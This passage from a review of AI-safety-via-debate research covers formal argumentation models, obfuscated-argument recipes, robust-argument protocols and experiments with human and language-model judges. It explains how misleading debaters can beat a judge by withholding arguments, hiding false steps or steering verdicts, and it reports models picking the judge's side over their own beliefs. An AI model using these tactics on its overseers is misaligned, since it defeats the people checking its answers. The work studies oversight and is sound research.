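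Players in this game can use only arguments built from their own knowledge and what their opponent has told them, so the prosecutor can't invent anything from scratch. The prosecutor knows that there was a light and that a light makes it possible to see unless it is broken, but ignores the exception. Sakama shows that if neither player's rules contain such exceptions, neither can make a dishonest claim.

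Sakama grades claims by how they fit the speaker's beliefs:

| Claim | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|
| Credible | The conclusion, for the reason given |
| Misleading | The conclusion, but for a different reason |
| Incredible | The conclusion on some ways of reconciling their beliefs, but not on all |
| Incorrect | Not the conclusion, but nothing that contradicts it |
| False | Something that contradicts the conclusion |

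The claim about the light is incorrect rather than false, because the prosecutor doesn't know that it was dark. Sakama advises a player who wants to win to make a credible claim if possible, then an incredible one, then an incorrect one, and a false one only as a last resort. Misleading claims are useless on this view, because the player could reach the same conclusion honestly. This seems to overlook that the honest argument may be easier to attack. For example, if the prosecutor's real reason for placing the suspect at the scene is a witness whom the defence can discredit, the defence may find it harder to attack a fingerprint that the prosecutor knows is from another day.

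The honest player always wins in one case, when they know everything the opponent knows and more. This result doesn't cover two equally well-informed AI systems, or a liar who knows something the honest player doesn't, like the prosecutor who knows about the light.

### Exposing a dishonest opponent

The defence can refute the claim about the light if it knows that the light was broken. To show that the prosecutor was dishonest, it also has to know that the prosecutor knew this too. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, therefore give each debater a second graph of the arguments they think their opponent has. A listener can challenge an argument that, according to the listener's second graph, the speaker shouldn't accept. The speaker then has to answer at once or lose.

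In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory and tells him that Charlie is generous. Bob replies that she knows Charlie is strict and is hiding it. Alice answers that Charlie gave her an excellent grade for a mediocre report. Bob has heard that many students failed, and accuses her of hiding that too. She has no answer and loses. She could have cleared herself honestly by admitting that Charlie is strict and pointing out that he can help Bob's career. But once she has brought up her grade, she has to defend that answer, and it is too late to use the better argument.

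In another version, Alice dismisses the failures as a rumour and says that the published results show everybody passed. She knows an argument that defeats this reply, but Bob doesn't, so his suspicion disappears. The procedure can therefore clear a dishonest speaker, and it can also condemn an honest one, because anybody who fails to answer a challenge loses, even if they were hiding nothing. Takahashi and Yokohama assume that Bob never credits Alice with an argument she doesn't have. Two copies of the same AI model might come close to meeting this assumption, but two different models might not.

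An opponent can also expose a lie by drawing out a contradiction, without knowing what the speaker knows. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) describe a murder suspect whose identity card turned up near the scene. He says somebody stole it. The prosecutor claims that nobody else was near the scene, and the suspect replies that he was at another facility. But nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the card can't have been stolen. If the prosecutor had taken a bribe not to mention that nobody else was nearby, the suspect would not have given the alibi that exposed his lie.

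In a zero-sum debate, a losing debater might as well try a fake rebuttal, since even a slim chance of winning is better than none. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a game that isn't zero-sum, in which the winner of a judgment gets 1 and the loser gets −2. If debates are likely enough to continue, a debater does better to concede than to offer a rebuttal that the opponent will expose, so honesty is an equilibrium, though there may be others.

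### When it pays to disclose everything

*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) studies a game in which all participants submit their arguments at once and the judge applies the grounded rule to the combined graph. Each participant wants the judge to accept one particular argument, their *focal argument*. The game is *strategy-proof* if submitting exactly the arguments they have is a dominant strategy for every participant.

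Their main example has the same graph as the first four arguments about the car. Suppose the seller holds 1 and 4, a mechanic holds 2 and a rival dealer holds 3. The seller wants the judge to accept 4. If everyone discloses everything, the judge rejects it. But the seller can win without saying anything false by withholding 1, the argument about the new number plates. The judge then accepts 2, which defeats 3, and therefore accepts 4.

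The seller gains because argument 1 *indirectly attacks* argument 4, meaning that an odd number of attacks leads from one to the other (1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 4). Rahwan and colleagues prove that the game is strategy-proof if people can hide arguments but not make them up, and nobody holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks their own focal argument. Adding an argument can overturn an accepted one only through an odd chain of attacks, so disclosing another argument never hurts the person who discloses it under these conditions.

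The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the seller also holds argument 5, about the replacement gearbox, they gain nothing by hiding the new number plates, because argument 5 defeats argument 3 anyway.

If people can also make arguments up, the theorem further requires that no argument a participant lacks can defend their focal argument, either directly or through a longer chain with an even number of attacks. The car debate violates this condition too, because if the mechanic says nothing, the seller can defeat the rival dealer's argument by falsely claiming to have seen different number plates in the log. In an open debate, almost any attack has some conceivable answer, so it is hard to see when the condition would hold. The theorem comes close to assuming its own conclusion, that lying doesn't help, and Rahwan and colleagues themselves write that it "may appear obvious in hindsight".

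The condition on hiding also fails for the debater who matters most, a misleading one who knows the whole truth, because that debater holds arguments against their own answer. But debate needs less than strategy-proofness, which requires disclosure to be best whatever the others do. If the rival dealer also knows about the new number plates, the rival will mention them, and the seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed interests can provide this protection, which requires a competent opponent and enough time to present everything.

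### Simulated dishonesty

In *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), Kokusho and Takahashi simulated the game with challenges on five graphs of fewer than 20 arguments. One player knew the whole graph and the other knew about half of it. Only one player started with any idea of what the other knew. For each of the four ways to assign these two advantages, they ran every possible dialogue from 50 starting positions. The table shows the share of starting positions from which the persuader won at least as many dialogues as they lost.

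| Knows the whole graph | Has an idea of the other's knowledge | Both may deceive | Only the listener may | Only the persuader may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Listener | Listener | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Persuader | Listener | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Listener | Persuader | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Kokusho and Takahashi found that allowing the persuader to deceive had no significant effect, changing the result in at most two of 50 positions. But in two positions, an honest persuader lost every dialogue, while a dishonest one could win some. In one of these, the dishonest persuader won 22 dialogues, or 2% of the total. Being allowed to deceive gave the persuader extra arguments, and these gave it more chances to catch the listener being dishonest.

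These averages are a poor guide to how trained debaters would do, because they count every possible dialogue equally, as if the players picked their moves at random. A debater who plans ahead would try to reach one of the 22 winning dialogues, and the averages don't show how often the listener could prevent this.

### Choosing what to say can be hard

Planning ahead is difficult when the opponent has private arguments, because a true statement can help the other side. Governatori and colleagues give an example in which everybody knows the facts a, d and f, and one player wants to establish b by arguing "a, therefore b", or "d, therefore c, therefore b". Only the opponent knows that c implies e, and that e and f together count against b. The player wins by making only the first argument. If the player makes both, the opponent can use c to derive e, and the player loses. With different private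 rules, the player wins by making every argument and loses by making only the first.

Governatori and colleagues prove that finding a winning set of arguments can be computationally hard even for a single turn. A player with 30 private arguments has over a billion sets to choose from. Liars and honest players face the same problem, so its difficulty doesn't favour the truth unless the honest player's search is easier for some other reason.

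### Arguments without a world

Kovařík and Carey considered this literature less relevant to AI debate because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract conclusions, and because it takes the arguments and their structure as given, whereas they wanted to connect arguments to a model of the world.

Retracting conclusions doesn't seem like much of an obstacle. If we draw the paper's stalling example as an argument graph, the fix attacks the problem, the problem attacks the original claim, and the grounded rule gives the same verdicts as the paper's judge.

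A much more serious objection is that the model leaves out the actual state of the world. The car graph doesn't show whether the gearbox works, so one cannot calculate a debate error. Strategy-proofness guarantees only the verdict that the judge would reach after seeing every argument the participants have, and that verdict can be wrong. Caminada describes officials who believed, based on official reserve figures, that the world had 40 years of oil left. Few knew that oil-producing countries had an incentive to inflate those figures because their production quotas depended on them. If none of the participants in a debate knows this, they can all disclose everything and the judge will still accept the 40-year estimate.

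A designer could connect the models to a world by letting the facts determine which arguments each debater has, much as the facts determine which cases each economist can cite in Heckett and Conitzer's debate. To rule out invented arguments, Rahwan and colleagues already assume a verifier who can check that each argument has some plausible evidence behind it. But plausible evidence can support a false conclusion, so the designer would also need to know how often the surviving arguments point to the true answer.

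## Argument trees in which debaters can challenge each other's claims

A designer can keep a debate tied to the facts by making the debaters split their claims into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues tried at OpenAI, each debater supports a claim with a few sub-claims, and the opponent can object to any of them. The debate moves down to one disputed sub-claim at a time, and whoever is right about the last one wins. If every claim splits in two, ten levels give 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, and the judge looks at only one of them.

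In their worked example, two debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater says eight and the dishonest one says nine. The dishonest debater claims that five of them are no larger than 10, and the honest debater says four, so they debate that count next. The dishonest debater then claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10", and the honest debater says there is only one. The judge can settle this without counting the primes up to 20.

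The dishonest debater is exploiting an ambiguity in the word "between". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, the claim that it contains two primes is false. A debater who never says which meaning is intended can switch to whichever one the opponent isn't attacking. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the claim, which doesn't know how the debate continued. In the example, the copy says that 5 doesn't count, so the honest debater disputes the number of primes. If the copy had said that 5 counts, the honest debater would have disputed the addition. An AI debater is easy to copy, but human debaters can only approximate this procedure.

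### What challenges do for the hard questions

Rohin Shah argued that challenges like these remove the failures that Kovařík and Carey found in feature debate. Suppose 1,024 coins lie under cups and all show heads, but a misleading debater says at least one shows tails. In feature debate, the honest debater would have to lift every cup. With challenges, the honest debater asks which coin shows tails. The misleading debater has to name one, and the debate ends when the judge lifts that cup and sees heads.

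Shah acknowledged that the rules might forbid this question, since "which coin?" is more complicated than the yes-or-no question under debate. In that case, the honest debater can use binary search. The misleading debater has to say whether any of coins 1 to 512 are tails, and whether any of coins 513 to 1,024 are. At least one answer has to be yes, and the honest debater challenges it. Each challenge halves the range, so after ten challenges the debaters disagree about a single coin.

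The same method works if the question is whether the number of heads is odd. A debater who falsely says "odd" has to say whether each half of the coins has an odd or even number of heads, and the two answers have to add up to "odd". At least one of the answers is false, and ten challenges again lead to a single coin. In feature debate, even lifting 1,023 of the cups would have left the judge's probability of "odd" at 1/2.

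Challenges also stop stalling. In the drug trial, the honest debater needed twelve replies to answer six problems, two for each. When challenged, the misleading debater has to say which of the six makes the trial unsound. If it is the power cut, the honest debater explains the generator in two replies and wins without discussing the other five.

With N rounds, feature debate could guarantee the truth on questions that depend on N features. Binary search raises this to 2ᴺ features for questions that split as neatly as these. Shah accepted that some questions don't split this way, and that even 2ᴺ features is a limit. He suggested exceeding it by repeating the process, with debaters trained in one iteration helping to judge the next. The 2ᴺ limit fits Kovařík's suspicion that every set of rules restricts what a debater can explain.

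The examples also assume that the honest debater knows every coin and so can always tell which half of the range contains the lie.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a misleading debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a wrong conclusion in which a few steps are false but neither debater knows which. Both may still know that the conclusion is wrong.

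Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a misleading debater says that it is prime, picks some number X below its square root, and claims:

1. No factor lies between 1 and X.
2. No factor lies between X and the square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime, so at least one is false. But the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge. A debater who always knew which to challenge could find a factor by asking about different values of X, halving the range each time.

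Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying, and give a recipe for making them.

Suppose F is the false claim that the misleading debater has to defend. The debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues:

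- Claim 1: A is true.
- Claim 2: If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is claim 1, and if A is true, it is claim 2, because F is false. A debater who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The misleading debater can then split both claims again, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

- Claim 1.1: If B is true, then claim 1 is true.
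- Claim 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then claim 1 is true.
- Claim 2.1: If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- Claim 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the four claims is therefore false, whatever the facts are:

| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
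| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

After ten levels of splitting, only one of the 1,024 claims is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every split reaches it with probability 1/1,024, and the misleading debater wins otherwise.

Barnes and colleagues describe a similar trick with numbers. Suppose both debaters can count the primes in a short range exactly but can only estimate how many are in a long one. A misleading debater whose total is too high by eight can add four to the estimate for each half of the range, then two to each quarter, and so on. After ten halvings, only about eight of the 1,024 short ranges have a wrong count, so a path chosen at random ends at one of them less than 1% of the time.

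The honest debater can truthfully say, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where." The judge can't reward this, because a misleading debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a step will rarely help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step of the obfuscated argument is right too. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was whether it was about 100% or 96% certain. A judge would need to be extremely precise to decide a debate on such a difference.

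Obfuscated arguments can undermine the main practical advantage of following one path down a tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) compares two ways to debate an AI system's reasoning. Suppose the reasoning takes 1,000 large steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 small steps. If one debater writes out all million small steps, the opponent can point to a wrong one and the judge can check it. This works even if the debaters have limited computing power, but a million steps may be too many to write. Writing out the 1,000 large steps and explaining only the one that the opponent disputes would take 2,000 steps in total. But if only one large step is wrong and the opponent doesn't know which, the opponent has to check all of them, which brings the total back to about a million.

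As a possible remedy, the post suggests that the opponent could challenge the first debater to solve similar problems, to show that problems of this kind can be solved. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask where the factors of the product lie, which the opponent knows but a bluffing debater doesn't. The post reports that this works for some problems and fails for others.

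### False rebuttals that convince the judge

A debater who finds a flaw still needs the judge to recognise it. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from the hopeful assumption that every bad argument, and every bad rebuttal, has a rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it.

In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with $100. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The judge changes sides after each reply and can't tell whether another reply would reverse the verdict again.

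The assumption leaves open whether good arguments also have rebuttals that are false but convincing. In the discussion below the post, Shah worked out what follows in different cases:

- If chains of convincing replies always run out before the debate does, the honest debater gets the last word. Every equilibrium is then honest.
- If every argument, good or bad, has a convincing rebuttal, honest and dishonest debaters are in exactly the same position. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can favour one over the other.
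- If only some good arguments have convincing false rebuttals, honesty usually pays, but sometimes a dishonest strategy does equally well.

Demski's scoring rule gives a debater 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and takes 2 points from the debater it defeats. This can discourage true rebuttals as well as false ones. If an honest debater gains 1 point for exposing a lie but then loses 2 if the opponent gives a convincing false reply, exposing the lie is worthwhile only if the opponent does this less than half the time. If it happens 60% of the time, the honest debater loses 0.2 points on average by exposing the lie and does better to concede and let it stand.

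Demski agreed that honesty can't be the only equilibrium if sufficiently clever debaters can find a convincing rebuttal to anything. Demski still hoped that true rebuttals are easier to find than false ones, so that training would discover the true ones first.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

If the debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, Barnes and Christiano concluded, the judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find them. The argument has to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are. Li and colleagues build a debate protocol around robust arguments:

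1. Alice answers the question. She splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone has agreed on in advance, such as majority vote, must turn these into her answer.
2. Bob calculates how fragile this argument is. If its fragility exceeds a set limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
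4. After a set number of levels, the judge checks the one claim that is left. Alice wins if she was right about it.

In the example of the research papers, suppose Alice wrongly says that most of the 99 papers support some method, when at most 49 do. The more papers she says support it, the more of her claims must be false, and the more likely Bob is to pick a false one at random.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest false claims if her conclusion is wrong | Bob's chance of picking a false claim | Fractional block sensitivity |
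|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is Li and colleagues' measure of fragility, which is defined using *sensitive blocks*. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. If she claims 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, but if she claims 50, any one of them does.

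Now give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

With 66 papers claimed, each needs a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or 3.9. With 50 claimed, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. (Li and colleagues start from an equivalent definition that puts weights on the blocks instead.)

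Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights tᵢ add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding them.

### The cost of not knowing where the flaw is

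If every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the tree has d levels, Bob's random choices lead from a false conclusion to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice never loses, so the debate can be run many times, and a single loss proves her wrong. If ρ = 4, d = 3 and Alice splits each claim into 99, the tree ends in 970,299 claims, but Bob's chance is at least 1/64 per run, so 293 runs catch a false conclusion with 99% probability. If ρ is 50, the same level of confidence takes about 576,000 runs.

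If Alice asserts a conjunction, such as the claim that all 1,024 coins show heads, the sensitivity is as high as it can be, at 1,024. Splitting the coins in half repeatedly doesn't lower the sensitivity, because each split has a sensitivity of 2 and ten levels of splits give 2¹⁰, which is also 1,024. Shah's binary search needed only ten challenges because the honest debater knew which half was false. Bob has to guess, so he may need a thousand runs or more.

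A correct proof with 500 essential steps has the same problem. If the limit on fragility is lower than 500 and Alice can't find a more robust way to argue, she loses even though she is right. This failure is safe, because the judge doesn't accept anything false, but it makes the protocol less useful. The opposite claim about the coins is easy to debate. If Alice says that they aren't all heads because coin 317 shows tails, the sensitivity is 1, and Bob goes straight to coin 317.

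Li and colleagues' lower bound applies to protocols that use human judgment only as a black box, obtaining verdicts on particular questions without access to how people reach them. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that the claims at the bottom of the tree are all different, and that Bob and the judge together look up m of them. Then some change to the facts would reverse the truth of Alice's main claim, but Bob and the judge would notice it with probability at most m/ρᵈ. To give the right verdict 95% of the time both with and without this change, they have to look up at least 0.9ρᵈ claims. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that means at least 58 claims. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree.

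The bound doesn't conflict with the binary search because it counts Bob's lookups as well as the judge's work. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. It might instead open the black box, as some classical results in complexity theory do, but they consider this implausible for human judgment because the protocol would have to "read the code" of how people judge.

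### Why honesty is dominant here

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol because neither side has to adapt to the other. To defend a true claim, Alice only has to split it robustly and answer every sub-claim correctly. To attack a false claim, Bob calculates his probabilities from the structure of her argument alone, so the same method works whatever strategy she uses.

The earlier protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *prover-estimator debate*, handles the same class of questions but has a weaker guarantee. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Alice therefore has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. Suppose her argument has 1,024 steps and she has hidden one false step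 where neither debater can find it. Bob can give every step a probability of 0.999, which leaves enough doubt for the conclusion to be false. Alice loses because she can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

Bob could assign the same probabilities if all 1,024 steps were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a *stability* condition, under which small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion. Li and colleagues show that this condition amounts to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

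To win against a false claim, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The proof builds them from her own strategy, which is why the theorem needs a Stackelberg equilibrium. The guarantee that Bob wins holds only on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to a particular question.

Both protocols require less of Bob than the 2018 theorem, under which he has to find the false sub-claim himself. But Alice must still be able to find a robust argument for whatever is true, and neither paper shows how often such arguments exist for the questions people care about.

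### Influencing the judge while arguing for the truth

A debater can steer the judge while giving the right answer. Holland and colleagues imagine a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. If several pieces of evidence show that the bridge is unsafe, the debater can choose the ones that hint at neglect.

This kind of influence is slow in the protocol that was analysed mathematically, where a debater reports a long series of probabilities. To keep the chance of winning almost unchanged, the debater has to shift each report by less than 1/2,400. The information conveyed per round depends on the square of the shift, so it takes millions of rounds to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question. A debater who can choose which evidence to present about a bridge could convey that much in one sentence.

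Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent reports, which exposes a steady shift too small to detect in any one of them. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. The method requires a correct value to compare each report with, which is much harder to specify for a selection of evidence about a bridge.

### Whether debaters can learn the winning strategy

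All these guarantees describe how well the debaters could do if they knew how the judge decides. During training, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this learning can go wrong even in a tiny game.

The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A Proposer gives an answer and makes one of two arguments, and a Responder replies "yes" or "no". One argument is decisive, so if the Proposer makes it, the judge gives the right answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer makes the other argument, the judge repeats the Responder's reply. At first the Proposer knows neither the right answer nor which argument is decisive. It starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them as long as it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

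If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer, every wrong combination loses, and the Proposer finds the right one after 1.5 losses on average. But if the Responder always agrees, a Proposer who starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument wins every round and never changes. The Proposer starts this way one time in four, so over 1,000 rounds the debaters give at least 250 wrong answers on average.

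Scoring the Responder by its worst-case number of losses, a standard method, doesn't penalise it for agreeing with the Proposer, even though agreeing looks like an obvious mistake. A Responder who faces a perfect Proposer loses every round whatever it says, so every strategy has the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only avoidable losses, which makes contradicting the Proposer the better strategy in this game.

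Even with better scoring, opposing each other isn't always the best way for debaters to learn. In another of their examples, the Proposer can only guess which argument will survive the Responder's reply, so it can guarantee only that it loses no more than half the rounds. It can meet this guarantee and still give the wrong answer in half of all rounds. Two debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. But this cooperation assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, and the designers of debate hoped to avoid that assumption.

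Learning from debate is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess, k wrong answers lead to roughly k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number d, there are problems on which cooperating debaters can make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, however the debaters learn.

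## What tests with people and language models show

In most of the mathematical models, the debaters know the truth, choose their own answers and argue as well as possible. Experiments can rarely meet all three conditions at once. Most give one debater the true answer and the other a false one, then count how often the judge picks the true one. This measures how well the judge rejects that particular false answer, but it doesn't show which answers the debaters would have chosen themselves or whether a better liar would have won.

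### Single pixels and a naive judge

The 2018 digit game, on which feature debate is directly based, is the test closest to the formal models. Irving and colleagues trained its naive judge on random pixels. A search program played both sides, simulating 10,000 continuations before every move and checking how the judge would respond to them.

In one version, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The program tried all nine false digits on every image, and the honest side won only if all nine failed. In a version that was harder for the honest side, the liar named no digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess. The table shows how often the honest side won.

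| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Lie named in advance, honest side opens | Lie named in advance, honest side speaks last | No lie named, honest side opens | No lie named, honest side speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 81.5% |

Speaking last gained the honest side about three points when the liar had named a digit, and 14 to 17 points when it hadn't. Once the liar commits to a digit, the honest side only has to show pixels that rule out that digit, whereas an uncommitted liar can switch to another. The answering phase in Kovařík and Carey's model also requires this commitment.

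Assigning the sides does little harm in this experiment, because the liar tried every false answer and both sides played nearly optimally. If the true digit beats all nine others in both speaking orders, two debaters with a free choice would both name it. The result therefore supports the hope that honesty can win with far fewer disclosures than Proposition 9 requires. Irving and colleagues suggest that honesty wins because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than ones that convincingly show a lie. This explanation is plausible for the shape of a digit, but it would fail if the question were whether the image has an odd number of white pixels.

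### People and language models as judges

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, much like the wrong priors that worried Kovařík and Carey. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied such judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement about each. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

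In the study, 507 people each judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate about the statements they had to choose between. Others took part in a *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues unopposed for an answer that may be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement from debate is less impressive than the percentages make it seem. Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it, but 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The evidence is stronger if we include the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In the combined sample, 61.3% were right after reading, which would rarely happen by luck.

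People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so the judges had some idea of how well the debate had settled the question. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Group discussion added nothing to what people had learned from reading the debate.

Language models benefited less. Without any instructions about what to believe, the larger models picked the true statement at least 84% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It would have done much better by ignoring the debate. This casts doubt on the assumption that a judge draws the right conclusions from what the debaters reveal.

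Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

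Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they measured judges' average performance, not their worst-case performance, because the debaters argued for fixed statements. A debater free to choose its own statement could look for the falsehood that is hardest to refute.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports experiments in which the judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no secret facts to reveal. A stronger model, the proposer, solved programming problems or visual puzzles. The same model, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. The proposer and critic then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer argued alone.

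The table gives the critic's effect on a 100-point score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge worked things out independently when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
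| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

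Judges who stop checking are also a problem for the formal models. Feature debate excludes false reports because a liar would lose as soon as the judge checked the disputed feature, but that deterrent disappears if the judge summarises the speeches instead of checking.

The most surprising result is that the rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the formal models in which extra rounds and the last word decide the outcome, but the type of question may explain it. A program is correct only if it handles every permitted input, so if the critic's opening identifies one input that fails, the rebuttals can add little.

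The critic could also agree with the proposer, so the game was not zero-sum. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about these experiments, objected that the format sounded more like a grader with assistance than like debate, and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment therefore can't show whether rebuttals are useless against an opponent who gains from misleading the judge.

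An earlier test, reported by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026, did let both participants choose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks, and showing the judge only the answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and debate made this worse. Experiments that always assign one side the true answer can't detect this failure. It also differs from the false equilibria in feature debate, because these debaters may not have known the right answer.

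### Arguing for what one believes

A debater who defends a wrong answer may sincerely believe it. In their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, Carro and colleagues therefore measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They asked four language models each of 300 questions five times, then reworded the questions and asked again. They kept the 145 questions for which no model's answer changed with the rewording. The models then debated one another, and each argued both sides of every question.

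All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, also a language model, tends to share the debaters' opinions, so they win more often on the side they believe even if they argue no better for it. When the two sides spoke simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating.

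This would also explain a result that Carro and colleagues call paradoxical. They had another model compare individual arguments without showing it who wrote them or what the writer believed. It rated the arguments that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

In some debates, models could choose their side after reading a description of a judge whose supposed views conflicted with their own. They often chose the judge's side, but rarely argued against their own view when they had no description. This supports the assumption that debaters argue for the answer they expect to win with, even when they believe a different one.

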